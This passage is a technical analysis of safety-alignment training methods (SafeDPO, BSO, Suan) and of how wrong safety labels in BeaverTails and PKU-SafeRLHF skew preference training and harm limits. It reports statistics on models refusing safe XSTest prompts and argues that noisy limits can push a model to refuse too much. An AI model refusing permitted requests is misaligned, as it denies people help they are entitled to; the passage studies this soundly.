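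2. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them, so that the safe response wins.
3. If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

The example record falls under the second rule, so A wins. The size of the score gaps doesn't matter, so a dull refusal beats an unsafe answer even if that answer is very helpful or only slightly unsafe.

The rules come from the strict version of the constraint, in which every unsafe response must have probability zero. Kim and colleagues express this by giving unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity and leaving the rewards of safe ones unchanged. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response then beats an unsafe one with certainty, which justifies the swap. For two unsafe responses, the formula subtracts infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Kim and colleagues drop these pairs because the ideal model would never produce either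 response. That is reasonable, but it removes any prompt whose only pair has two unsafe responses, and the model may well need training on that prompt.

SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ to mixed pairs. With *g* as before for the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability, the loss on the swapped record is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(A) - g(B)] - \Delta\big).$$

Each update gets weaker as the value inside the brackets of σ increases. Without a margin, the update strength starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 by the time β[*g*(A) − *g*(B)] reaches 3. With a margin of Δ = 5, it starts at 0.99 and is still 0.88 when β[*g*(A) − *g*(B)] reaches 3, so training keeps separating A from B for much longer.

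Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change which model is optimal. In the example, A always wins the swapped pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and no finite gap is best. Adding a margin of 5 does not change this. In experiments, the share of harmless responses stayed high for Δ between 0 and 20, even at 0, but helpfulness fell at Δ = 50.

The swap matters much more than the margin. Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with DPO on several arrangements of the same data, using XSTest, a benchmark that contains unsafe prompts as well as safe ones that may sound dangerous.

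| Training | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness order | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, pairs with an unsafe winner removed | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness order | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second and fourth rows use the same pairs, except that SafeDPO swaps and keeps the mixed conflicting pairs, such as the example record, while the filter removes them. SafeDPO was already safe on its main benchmark without a margin, so the swapped pairs probably account for most of the difference. Filtering alone left the model with too few examples of a safe answer being preferred to a more helpful unsafe one. The gain in safety came with refusals of about one safe prompt in eight.

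### BSO: the penalty as a shift in log-odds

*BSO* replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty *C*. Each response gets the score *r* − *Cs*, where *s* is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The exact solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - C\,s(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Take the more helpful response *w* and the other response *l*, divide one probability by the other, and take logarithms. The normalising sum cancels:

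$$\log\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)} + \frac{r(w)-r(l)}{\beta} - \frac{C(s_w - s_l)}{\beta}.$$

The rewards are unknown, but the Bradley-Terry model ties their difference to the probability *p*_help that an annotator finds *w* more helpful. Since *p*_help = σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), the difference is log(*p*_help/(1 − *p*_help)), or logit(*p*_help) for short. The target is therefore

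$$\log\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)} + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{help}})}{\beta} - \frac{C(s_w - s_l)}{\beta}.$$

For the example record, *w* is the unsafe response B and *l* is the safe response A, so *s_w* − *s_l* = 1. Suppose 80% of annotators find B more helpful and β is 0.1. The logit of 0.8 is log 4, or 1.386, and dividing by β gives 13.86.

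| *C* | Change from helpfulness | Change from the penalty | Total change in log-ratio | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13.86 | 0 | +13.86 | About a million times higher |
| 5 | +13.86 | −50 | −36.14 | About 5 × 10¹⁵ times lower |

The direction changes at *C* = 1.386, where the penalty equals the helpfulness gap. The factors are so extreme because they apply to whole responses. If two responses have 100 tokens each, a change of −36 in their log-ratio is about −0.36 per token.

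SafeDPO's margin follows in two lines. Write *u* = β[*g*(*w*) − *g*(*l*)] for the scaled gap between the two responses. At the target, *u* = logit(*p*_help) − *C*(*s_w* − *s_l*), and solving for the probability gives *p*_help = σ(*u* + *C*(*s_w* − *s_l*)). Making the recorded choices as probable as possible then means minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(u + C(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

After the swap, the winner is safe and the loser unsafe, so *s_w* − *s_l* = −1. The loss becomes −log σ(*u* − *C*), which is SafeDPO's loss with Δ = *C*. Kim and colleagues added the margin Δ as a practical aid, but in this derivation it is the penalty on an unsafe response.

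*BSO* derives training losses from Bregman divergences, which measure how far one quantity is from another. Each divergence gives a different loss with the same target, and the logistic one gives SafeDPO's loss.

### Does the proof cover swapped data?

The derivation above applies to the data before any swap. If the record lists B as the winner, the loss is −log σ(*u* + *C*), and reducing it still makes B more likely. The penalty only reduces the size of the gradient with respect to *u*, which falls from 0.5 to 0.007 at the start of training when *C* is 5.

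This would be enough with many annotators. If 80 of them chose B and 20 chose A, each of the 20 choices would push the model towards A with a strength of 0.99, and together they would easily outweigh the other 80. Training would settle at *u* = −3.61, which becomes the −36.14 in the table after division by β. But a record usually contains only one helpfulness preference. If it favours B, nothing in that record pushes the model towards A, so the correction has to come from similar records in which the safe response was preferred.

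Before training, *BSO* therefore swaps and drops pairs by the same rules as SafeDPO, but it gives a different reason, which is that a large *C* makes the original loss numerically unstable. It then applies a moderate *C* to the transformed data.

The original proof no longer covers this procedure, because it assumes that the winners follow *p*_help and that every possible pair can occur in the data. Swapping breaks the first assumption, and dropping the pairs with two unsafe responses breaks the second. In swapped data, the safe response wins every mixed pair, so a perfect fit requires σ(*u* − *C*) = 1, which only an infinite gap can achieve, whatever the value of *C*. A model trained to the end would therefore never produce B, instead of settling at the finite ratio in the table. The swap acts as an infinite penalty even before the moderate *C* is added.

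*BSO* reasonably calls the loss on transformed data a surrogate, but its theorems do not establish its claim that the transformation preserves the safety guarantees. Kim and colleagues' results fill part of this gap because they concern transformed data and the strict constraint, but they cover only the logistic loss. The other BSO losses probably have the same limit, since they all push towards the recorded winner at every step, but that would need a separate proof.

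An infinite penalty is also more than a developer needs. Kim and colleagues show that the share of unsafe responses stays below ε if

$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

where δ is the smallest share of safe responses that the reference model gives to any prompt. If rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1 and δ is 1%, a penalty of about 11.2 keeps unsafe responses below one in a thousand. Nearly all of that number comes from the range of the rewards. The result describes the ideal model for this penalty, however, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

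### Why the best penalty was neither small nor large

*BSO* tested its method on two small chat models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using about 27,000 training records from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The baselines included Safe RLHF, SACPO, SafeDPO and a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on both chat models, as scored by the Peking University group's reward and cost models. Training took little compute, with a run on a single processor lasting about 20 minutes for the smaller model and 45 minutes for the larger one.

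The researchers then varied *C* from 5 to 50 on the 0.5B model. Small values left the model helpful but barely safer. The best balance came at 30, where the model was slightly more harmless than the SafeDPO version. At 40 and above, both its reward and its harmlessness fell. The researchers attribute this decline to the penalty overwhelming the helpfulness signal.

If the swapped data really lead to the same ideal model for every *C*, the choice of *C* can affect only how training gets there and where it stops. The details of the loss then matter a great deal. BSO's experiments use a loss that gives extra weight to mixed pairs, with a setting *a* for the amount. The weight of a pair is

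$$W = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(R^{\,a+1} + R^{-a}\big), \qquad R = e^{-(u + C(s_w - s_l))}.$$

At the start of training, *u* is zero. Two responses with the same safety label give *R* = 1 and a weight of 0.5. A mixed pair at the chosen settings, *C* = 30 and *a* = 0.2, gives *R* = e³⁰ and a weight of about 10¹⁵. If these weights are applied as written, one mixed pair in a batch of 16 would far outweigh all the pairs that teach only helpfulness, until *u* came close to 30. The listed settings cap the overall size of each update, which would keep training from becoming unstable but would not restore the balance between pairs.

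This seems inconsistent with the paper's description of *C* as numerically moderate. Perhaps the code limits the weights further. If it doesn't, the decline at high *C* may be better evidence about this loss than about how heavily a developer should penalise harm. The results for *a* also suggest this, since both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed when *a* rose to 0.6 or 1.0.

The value of 30 should not be used as a rule of thumb, because it comes from one very small model and its effect depends on β and on the scale of the rewards. The researchers also seem to have chosen it on the same test prompts they used for the main comparison.

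### Suan: what a loss based on differences leaves open

*Suan* (September 2026) criticises DPO, SafeDPO and related losses because they depend only on the difference between two log-probabilities. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the refusal A falls from −50 to −60, while that of B falls from −55 to −95. The gap grows from 5 to 35, so the loss improves, but the model becomes far less likely to give the refusal it was supposed to learn. The lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data and so have no labels. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. In the *Suan* experiments on Google's Gemma-2, it was pronounced for both DPO and SafeDPO.

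The paper also argues that training almost never runs until the loss reaches its minimum, so the size and direction of the updates matter more than the theoretical optimum. This is a sensible response to the proofs above, because two losses with the same ideal model can produce very different models after a single pass through the data.

Suan's own loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y^+) - \log\pi(y^-) + \tau\big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

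The first part favours the preferred response *y*⁺ over the other. The second penalises any rise or fall in either response's probability, so a fall in the refusal's probability is now penalised too. SafeDPO subtracts its margin, which keeps the updates strong after the safe response is ahead, whereas Suan adds τ, so the updates weaken sooner.

The resulting preference is much weaker. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and training can change their probabilities freely, the two parts of the loss balance when the preferred response is about 13 times as likely as the other, at the recommended settings of τ = 1 and β = 0.1. In the worked example, the BSO target made the preferred response 5 × 10¹⁵ times as likely.

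*Suan* tested eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on the Alpaca instructions. The table gives averages over the eight models. Attack success is the share of malicious HarmBench prompts that produced an unsafe response. A judge model scored helpfulness on ordinary requests.

| Training | Attack success | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
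| Fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.4 |

Suan kept the models useful and avoided most needless refusals, but let through more than twice as many attacks as SafeDPO. Which method is better depends on the application. The comparison also favours Suan because the researchers tuned its settings partly on XSTest and left the other methods at their published defaults.

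DPO looks surprisingly safe here, given that it was the least safe method in Kim and colleagues' table. The training data probably explains the difference. *Suan* built training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K by selecting safe and unsafe responses by their labels, apparently making the safe one the winner. Its DPO model therefore learned to prefer safe responses, while Kim and colleagues' first DPO model learned to prefer helpful ones. A result for "DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF" is hard to interpret unless the paper states which field decided the winner.

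On this reading, Suan does not use the helpfulness preference, so the trained model's helpfulness has to come from the earlier fine-tuning and from staying close to the reference model. Suan would use the example record in the same way if annotators had found the refusal more helpful than the guide.

### Where each field of the record ends up

In the table, "through scores" means that a field affects training only by way of a reward or cost model.

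| Method | Helpfulness preference (B) | Harmlessness preference (A) | Safety labels (A safe, B unsafe) | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Through scores | Through scores | Through scores | Helps to score new responses |
| C-DPO | Through scores | Through scores | Through scores | Favours A or B, depending on λ |
| One-shot dual method, MoCAN | Through scores | Through scores | Through scores, if the safety model used them | Favours A or B, depending on λ |
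| One-shot dual method, PECAN | Used | Used | Discarded | Favours A or B, depending on λ |
| SACPO with DPO in both stages | Used in the first stage | Used in the second stage | Discarded | Pushes towards B, then towards A |
| SafeDPO | Overruled by the labels | Discarded | Decide the winner and add the margin | Favours A |
| BSO before the swap | Used | Discarded | Weaken the push | Pushes slightly towards B |
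| BSO as tested | Overruled by the labels | Discarded | Decide the winner and add the penalty | Favours A |
| Suan | Discarded | Discarded | Decide the winner | Favours A, up to a modest gap |

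## Errors in the safety labels and what they do to the constraint

SafeDPO, BSO and Suan all use the safety labels to determine which response wins a mixed pair, so a single wrong label can reverse the preference the model learns from that pair. If an annotator had marked the guide to violent crime as safe, SafeDPO would have trained the model to prefer it to the refusal. A cost model averages over many labels, so one error affects it less, but the labels also set its zero point, which errors can shift. The best estimates are that about one in ten BeaverTails labels is wrong. The error rate in the 2024 PKU-SafeRLHF labels is harder to assess.

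### How often annotators agree

Ji and colleagues report that annotators of BeaverTails-330k agreed on the safety label in 81.68% of cases. If each answer has one right label and annotators make independent mistakes at a rate *e*, two annotators agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which equals 81.68% when *e* is about 10.2%. Some of the agreement is due to chance, since two people labelling at random in the dataset's proportions would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.63.

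The 330k release lists each annotator's label as a separate row, so the same answer can have contradictory labels. Among answers with exactly three labels, a pairwise agreement of 81.68% implies that about 27% have a split vote.

Rows that give the same response different safety labels do little harm to a cost model, because its loss treats the label as probabilistic. If one vote in three is unsafe, the classification term alone is smallest at a cost of log(0.5), or −0.69, which means "probably safe". A method that builds preference pairs must treat each response as either safe or unsafe. Unless someone merges the rows first, the training script will use whichever label it reads, and the same text can be the safe response in one pair and the unsafe response in another.

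For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues give agreement rates between GPT-4 and four groups of people:

| | Crowdworkers | Quality inspectors | Project manager | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Crowdworkers | | 85.1% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Quality inspectors | | | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Project manager | | | | 88.2% |

The paper does not specify whether the table compares safety labels alone or also severity levels and categories, which would make agreement harder. The crowdworkers had also seen GPT-4's advice, so the formula above would underestimate the error rate. Oddly, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers more often than the crowdworkers did. Perhaps the crowdworkers overruled good advice fairly often, or GPT-4 and the researchers read the written rules more literally.

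Even the project manager and the researchers, who presumably knew the rules best, disagreed in nearly 12% of cases. More training for crowdworkers is unlikely to remove that part of the disagreement.

### Finding errors without clean labels

An auditor could relabel a sample by hand, but that is slow. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents Docta, a tool that looks for wrong labels using only the labels already in the file. It assumes that texts with very similar meanings should have the same true label.

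Docta first turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds the two most similar texts in the dataset. It then counts how often the three labels match. Let *p* be the share of texts that are truly unsafe, *m* the share of unsafe texts that annotators missed, and *f* the share of safe texts that they wrongly marked unsafe. If the three texts have the same true label, then

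$$P(\text{one unsafe label}) = p(1-m) + (1-p)f,$$
$$P(\text{two unsafe labels}) = p(1-m)^2 + (1-p)f^2,$$
$$P(\text{three unsafe labels}) = p(1-m)^3 + (1-p)f^3.$$

Here "two" means that a text and its nearest neighbour both have the label, and "three" means that the text and its two nearest neighbours all have it. Docta finds the left-hand sides by counting and solves for the three unknowns. If half of all texts are unsafe and both error rates are 10%, the three frequencies are 50%, 41% and 36.5%. With perfect labels, all three would be 50%. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which most labels are wrong, so one has to assume that most are right.

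These equations estimate how many labels are wrong. To find out which ones, Docta compares each label with those of a larger group of neighbours. If 80% of a text's neighbours are marked safe, the scoring formula gives the label "safe" a score of 0.97 and the label "unsafe" a score of 0.24. Docta ranks the texts marked safe and those marked unsafe separately, and flags the lowest-scoring texts in each group. The estimated error rates determine how many it flags. If an estimated 10% of 1,000 unsafe labels are wrong, it flags the bottom 100. The labels are binary, so correcting one means flipping it.

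Zhu and colleagues ran the tool on 11 datasets and flagged 6.16% of labels on average. That average is a poor guide to BeaverTails because two Anthropic datasets, with rates of 15.11% and 12.36%, raise it. The other nine average about 4.5%. In the dataset with the 15.11% rate, the researchers had split comparisons into single conversations and treated every preferred conversation as harmless, which created many of the errors.

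| | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flagged as wrong | 6.96% | 4.46% |
| Estimated share of safe answers marked unsafe | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Estimated share of unsafe answers marked safe | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Original labels that a human check found right | 89.33% | 91.51% |
| Labels found right after correction | 95.88% | 96.63% |

The SafeRLHF column covers the data that Dai and colleagues released in 2023, not the labels that annotators later made with GPT-4's help.

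### Why the estimates differ

The human check is the most direct evidence in this table. Its error rate was 10.7% for BeaverTails, close to the 10.2% that the agreement rate implies, and 8.5% for SafeRLHF. The check used about 200 answers from each dataset, so either figure could be off by about four points, and the difference between the datasets may be chance. The human annotator also read explanations from two versions of ChatGPT before deciding, so the "true" labels partly reflect how ChatGPT classifies answers.

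The share of labels that Docta flags is a poor estimate of the error rate. In a separate test on online comments, in-house annotators checked 1,000 flagged labels and 1,000 unflagged ones. They found errors in 415 of the flagged labels, so most of the flags were wrong, and in 189 of the unflagged ones. Zhu and colleagues report that Docta found 68.7% of the errors, but half of the labels in this test were flagged, compared with under 5% in the full dataset. Reweighting the results to match the full dataset lowers that figure to about a tenth. Docta seems to have done much better on BeaverTails, where flipping 7% of the labels removed more than half of the errors in the human check.

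The assumption about similar texts is also doubtful here. Two answers to the same dangerous question can share half their wording when only one of them is safe, and Docta would count the difference in their labels as an error. For many BeaverTails rows, the closest neighbour may be the same answer labelled by another annotator, since Zhu and colleagues used the release with repeated rows and do not describe merging them. In those cases Docta indirectly measures ordinary disagreement between annotators.

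One result suggests fewer errors. The cost model that Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails-30k matched 95.62% of the test labels, but if 10% of labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model could match only 90%. The 30k labels may be cleaner than the later ones, or many of the mistakes may follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as a consistent misreading of one kind of question. The test may also have been too easy, because most answers in this release appear in more than one comparison, and a random split of comparisons would put the same answers and labels in both the training and test sets. Two older models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the original BeaverTails and SafeRLHF labels matched only 86–88% of the test labels, which fits an error rate of about 10%.

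### Mistakes and differences of opinion

A label is wrong here if it differs from what a careful reader of the labelling rules would give. Some of the labels Docta flagged are clearly wrong. One BeaverTails annotator marked an answer as unsafe even though it told the user that there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books. A SafeRLHF annotator marked a list of insults for French people as safe.

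Other corrections are harder to judge. Docta changed the label of an answer about lock-picking tools from safe to unsafe, and of an answer about siphoning petrol from unsafe to safe. Either label is defensible in both cases. Docta also changed an answer about vaccines and autism from unsafe to safe. That answer ends with a statement that no scientific evidence supports a causal link, but only after several sentences on how vaccines might cause autism. Under the BeaverTails rule on misinformation about safety, this correction looks like a new error.

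The rules themselves contain judgments that many people would dispute. BeaverTails annotators had to treat even accurate statistics about disadvantaged groups as potentially harmful if the answer did not present them cautiously. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, incorrect sorting of household waste is minor environmental damage, and private discussion of "reactionary topics" is a minor threat to national security. An American company would probably label an answer on either subject safe, so whether a label is an error depends on whose rules are used.

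The agreement rate misses much of this kind of disagreement because the annotators had a lot in common. All the BeaverTails annotators were college-educated and had good English, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of views in the data. They planned to recruit more widely through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which would probably lower agreement even if the annotators were just as careful.

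In PKU-SafeRLHF, the "chosen" response is only the safer of two, and a separate label records whether it is safe. The share of chosen responses that are unsafe is therefore not an error rate for the safety labels. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from the dataset and found that 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. They conclude that the safety labels are "effectively inverted", although they acknowledge that a chosen response is only the safer of the two.

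GPT-4o-mini judged a surprisingly high share of the "chosen" responses unsafe. Only about 46% of PKU-SafeRLHF responses are labeled unsafe, and the safer response in a pair can be unsafe only if both are, so by the dataset's own labels the safer response should be unsafe in at most about 46% of pairs. Either GPT-4o-mini was much stricter than the annotators, the sample was unusual, or the "chosen" column recorded the more helpful response instead of the safer one. In another part of the study, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses, but those came from newly trained models, not from the dataset.

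*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on differences in definition. Its system retrieves passages from written safety policies, such as OpenAI's usage policies. One language model then generates arguments that a response is dangerous, and another generates arguments in its defence. A third model scores the breach of policy and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. The system labels the response safe if the scores total 2 or 3, borderline if they total 4, and unsafe if they total 5 or 6.

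On 180 answers from each dataset, the versions of this system matched 89–92% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels but only 59–75% of the BeaverTails labels. Most of the other automatic judges in the comparison showed a similar gap. Nearly all the sampled BeaverTails answers seem to have been labeled unsafe, so the judges were rating as safe answers that the annotators had rejected. Docta's estimate of false alarms is much too low to explain this. More likely, the BeaverTails labels reflect a stricter standard than the policies do.

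### One wrong label in a pair

Suppose now that annotators mark each response wrongly with an independent probability of 0.1, and take a pair like the example record, in which the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe. SafeDPO and BSO should swap this pair so that the safe response wins. What they actually do depends on the recorded labels:

- Both labels are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and the method swaps the pair as it should.
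- In 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases, only the safe response has the wrong label. Both responses now look unsafe, so the method drops the pair.
- In the remaining 10%, the unsafe response is marked safe. The method keeps the original order and trains the model towards the unsafe response.

In a tenth of that last group, or 1% of all cases, the safe response is also marked unsafe. The method then treats the pair as a safe response preferred over an unsafe one and applies the full safety margin in the wrong direction.

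The same calculation for the other types of pair shows where most of the damage comes from.

| True labels | Trained towards the intended response | Dropped | Trained towards the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, unsafe response more helpful | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Mixed, safe response more helpful | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Both safe | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Both unsafe | None intended | 81% | 19% |

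When both responses are safe, an error only reduces helpfulness somewhat. Errors are a bigger problem when both responses are unsafe. The method should drop all of these pairs, but in 19% of them at least one response is wrongly marked safe and enters the training data as the winner. If PKU-SafeRLHF has 29% both safe, 21% both unsafe and 50% mixed pairs, as roughly estimated earlier, and half of the mixed pairs have conflicts, about 9% of the pairs left for training would have an unsafe winner. More than half of these would be pairs that the method should have dropped.

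Real errors are not fully independent. An annotator who mistakes a dangerous question for an innocent one may mark both answers safe, and a GPT-4 suggestion can mislead annotators in the same way. If every error were of this kind and the error rate were 10%, the share of unsafe pairs that are missed would fall from 19% to 10%. The result for the first type of pair would hardly change, with 90% swapped and 10% trained towards the unsafe response.

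Some ways of preparing data turn one labelling error into several. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trains a model to rewrite harmful responses. It uses only the SafeRLHF pairs whose two responses have different safety labels, treating the unsafe response as the text to correct and the safe one as the correction. It also pairs every safe answer in BeaverTails with every unsafe answer to the same prompt. If a prompt has six unsafe answers and an annotator marks one of them safe, this method produces five training examples that present the mislabelled answer as the correction. With accurate labels, the prompt would have been discarded. The paper replaces the original labels with its own because it defines harm differently, so it does not inherit these particular errors.

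### What noise does to the margin

With perfect labels, the safe response wins every swapped pair, so SafeDPO's margin does not change the ideal model. The margin does change it when some labels are wrong, because the unsafe response then wins some of the many pairs like the example record, and the opposing updates balance at a finite gap between the two responses.

Let *u* be β[*g*(A) − *g*(B)], the scaled gap in favour of the refusal. Without a margin, 81 pairs push *u* up for every 10 that push it down, and training settles at *u* = log(8.1), about 2.1. With a margin of 5, the swapped pairs keep pushing for longer, and the balance moves to about 7. The margin therefore gives some protection against wrong labels, which may partly explain why it helps in practice. However, it protects only the side that most labels favour, so if most annotators wrongly labelled a kind of answer safe, more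 of the full-margin updates would point towards the unsafe response.

### How an error gets into the ranking

In BeaverTails, errors in the safety labels carry over into the harmlessness preferences, because annotators had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. Training on those preferences and ignoring the labels, as SACPO can, therefore does not avoid the errors.

When one of two unsafe answers is wrongly labelled safe, the pair looks mixed, so the annotator must rank that answer as less harmful even if it is the worse of the two. At the 10% error rate, 18% of pairs with two unsafe answers have exactly one wrong label. If the error is equally likely to fall on either answer, the ranking is reversed in half of these pairs, or 9% of all pairs with two unsafe answers. The true figure is probably lower, since annotators are more likely to mislabel the milder answer and could flag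 a label they disagreed with.

When the ranking is reversed, the cost model learns from the same mistake twice, once in the classification term for the answer wrongly labeled safe and once in the ranking term. Rankings made by people who had not seen the labels would at least have shown that something was wrong.

### Missed harms, false alarms and a 5% limit

Labels also tell a developer whether a trained model is within its limit. Suppose the limit is that at most 5% of responses may be unsafe, and that annotators or an automatic filter check a sample. With *t* for the true share of unsafe responses, the measured share *q* is

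$$q = t(1-m) + (1-t)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

The table shows the true share in a model that measures exactly 5%.

| Missed harms (*m*) | False alarms (*f*) | True share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 0% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10% | No model can measure 5% |

When unsafe responses are rare, false alarms matter more than missed harms because far more responses are safe. In the last row, a model that never gives an unsafe response still has a measured unsafe rate of 10%. The safety filter trained on PKU-SafeRLHF has a false-alarm rate of 7.65%, so if that rate held for the model's responses, no model could meet a 5% limit as measured by the filter. Training to meet such a limit can succeed only if the model learns to avoid safe responses that trigger false alarms, which would probably make it refuse too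 much.

But a developer should not simply put Docta's error rates into this formula. Dai and colleagues' annotators judged only 2.45% of their final model's responses harmful. If those annotators had raised false alarms on 12.5% of safe responses, as Docta estimates for SafeRLHF, they would have judged at least 12% harmful. They evidently raised far fewer false alarms on that model's responses than Docta's estimate suggests.

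In the BeaverTails team's own test, human annotators, GPT-4 and the team's filter disagreed much more about the answers of two Alpaca models than about those of two better-behaved models. Alpaca's half-helpful, half-dangerous answers are harder to label than clear refusals. An error rate measured on one model's responses can therefore be badly wrong for another's, so a developer needs a new estimate from the model under test.

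### What noise does to the cost scale

Safe RLHF limits the average of the costs, and wrong labels distort these costs in another way. Suppose that 99% of careful annotators would call response B unsafe and 1% would call response A unsafe. A cost model fitted only to the safety labels should give B a cost of 4.6 and A a cost of −4.6. If annotators also flip 10% of labels by accident, about 89% will mark B unsafe and 11% will mark A unsafe, and the costs shrink to 2.1 and −2.1.

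The zero point stays where it was, because the two kinds of error are equally common. Label noise would not change whether a mixture of such responses meets a limit of zero on the average cost, but it might change whether the mixture meets a stricter limit. If 10% of a model's responses resemble B and 90% resemble A, the average cost is −3.7 with clean labels and −1.7 with noisy ones. The model would meet Dai and colleagues' limit of −3 with clean labels but exceed it with noisy ones, although its behaviour is the same.

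Unequal error rates do more damage. Suppose annotators miss 20% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones as unsafe. Response B then gets a cost of 1.3 and A a cost of −2.8, so each safe response offsets about two unsafe ones. A model that gives unsafe responses 60% of the time would have an average cost of about −0.3 and meet a limit of zero, although its average would be +0.9 with clean labels.

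These figures use only the classification term. The ranking term stretches the scores again, by an amount that depends on the data, so the distortion in a real cost model is probably smaller. Docta's estimates for BeaverTails also point in the opposite direction, with more false alarms than missed harms, which would make the constraint slightly too strict. Ji and colleagues provide some reassuring evidence for PKU-SafeRLHF. They had annotators grade the safety of responses on a finer scale and found that a cost of zero fell between the lowest safe grade and the highest unsafe one. However, if the graders and labellers applied the same idea of safety, this test could not reveal their shared errors.

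The underlying weakness is an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model. In its formula, mistakes become rare as a response gets further from the boundary: at a cost of 6, only one annotator in 400 should mark the response safe. That describes honest uncertainty about borderline cases quite well. It does not describe an annotator who clicks the wrong box, which can happen with any response. The model has no other way to explain the stray labels, so it pulls the extreme costs towards zero. A small change to the formula would allow for them:

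$$P(\text{marked unsafe}) = f + (1-m-f)\,\sigma(c).$$

With the right error rates, the fitted costs return to 4.6 and −4.6. The developer still has to estimate those rates, which probably differ between categories of harm.

### More labels, or different ones

The simplest remedy for careless mistakes is to ask more people. If three annotators each make independent errors at a rate of 10%, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. BeaverTails-330k already has enough labels for this on many answers, and users only need to group the repeated rows. Adding labels to other datasets may be affordable. Zhu and colleagues mention a project that paid 1.5 cents per judgment of an online comment. At that price, two more labels for each of the 265,000 answers in PKU-SafeRLHF would cost about $8,000, though the real cost would be higher because checking an answer against 19 categories takes longer.

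A majority vote does nothing about errors that annotators share, such as a misunderstood rule or a mistaken suggestion from GPT-4.

Correcting the labels automatically seems to improve safety classifiers modestly. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, to tell safe from unsafe answers, using either the original or the corrected labels. On test answers whose label Docta had left unchanged, the correction raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. The gains were larger, about four to five points, when each model was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, original or corrected. But the smaller gains are more trustworthy, because flipping unusual labels to match their neighbours makes any test easier. They also suggest that an ordinary classifier can learn fairly well despite the errors in these datasets.

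Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. They trained every model in their main comparison on the filtered data, so the results do not show how much the filtering helped. Such filtering also replaces the dataset's definition of harm with the judge's. Their judge checked for dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, so an answer that infringes copyright, which PKU-SafeRLHF counts as harmful, might well pass. This may be an advantage for a developer with a clear policy of its own. Suleymanov and colleagues' system makes the policy explicit and can label answers borderline, which would let a developer send only the doubtful ones to people for review.

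### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach keeps the labels and changes the training loss. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each recorded preference is wrong with probability ε. Its loss mixes the two possible orders:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded order}) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{reversed order}),$$

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss. With ε = 0.1, the loss on a pair stops falling once the scaled gap reaches log 9, or about 2.2, so no single wrong label can push the model very far.

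Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, instead tries to cancel the errors:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded order}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{reversed order})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

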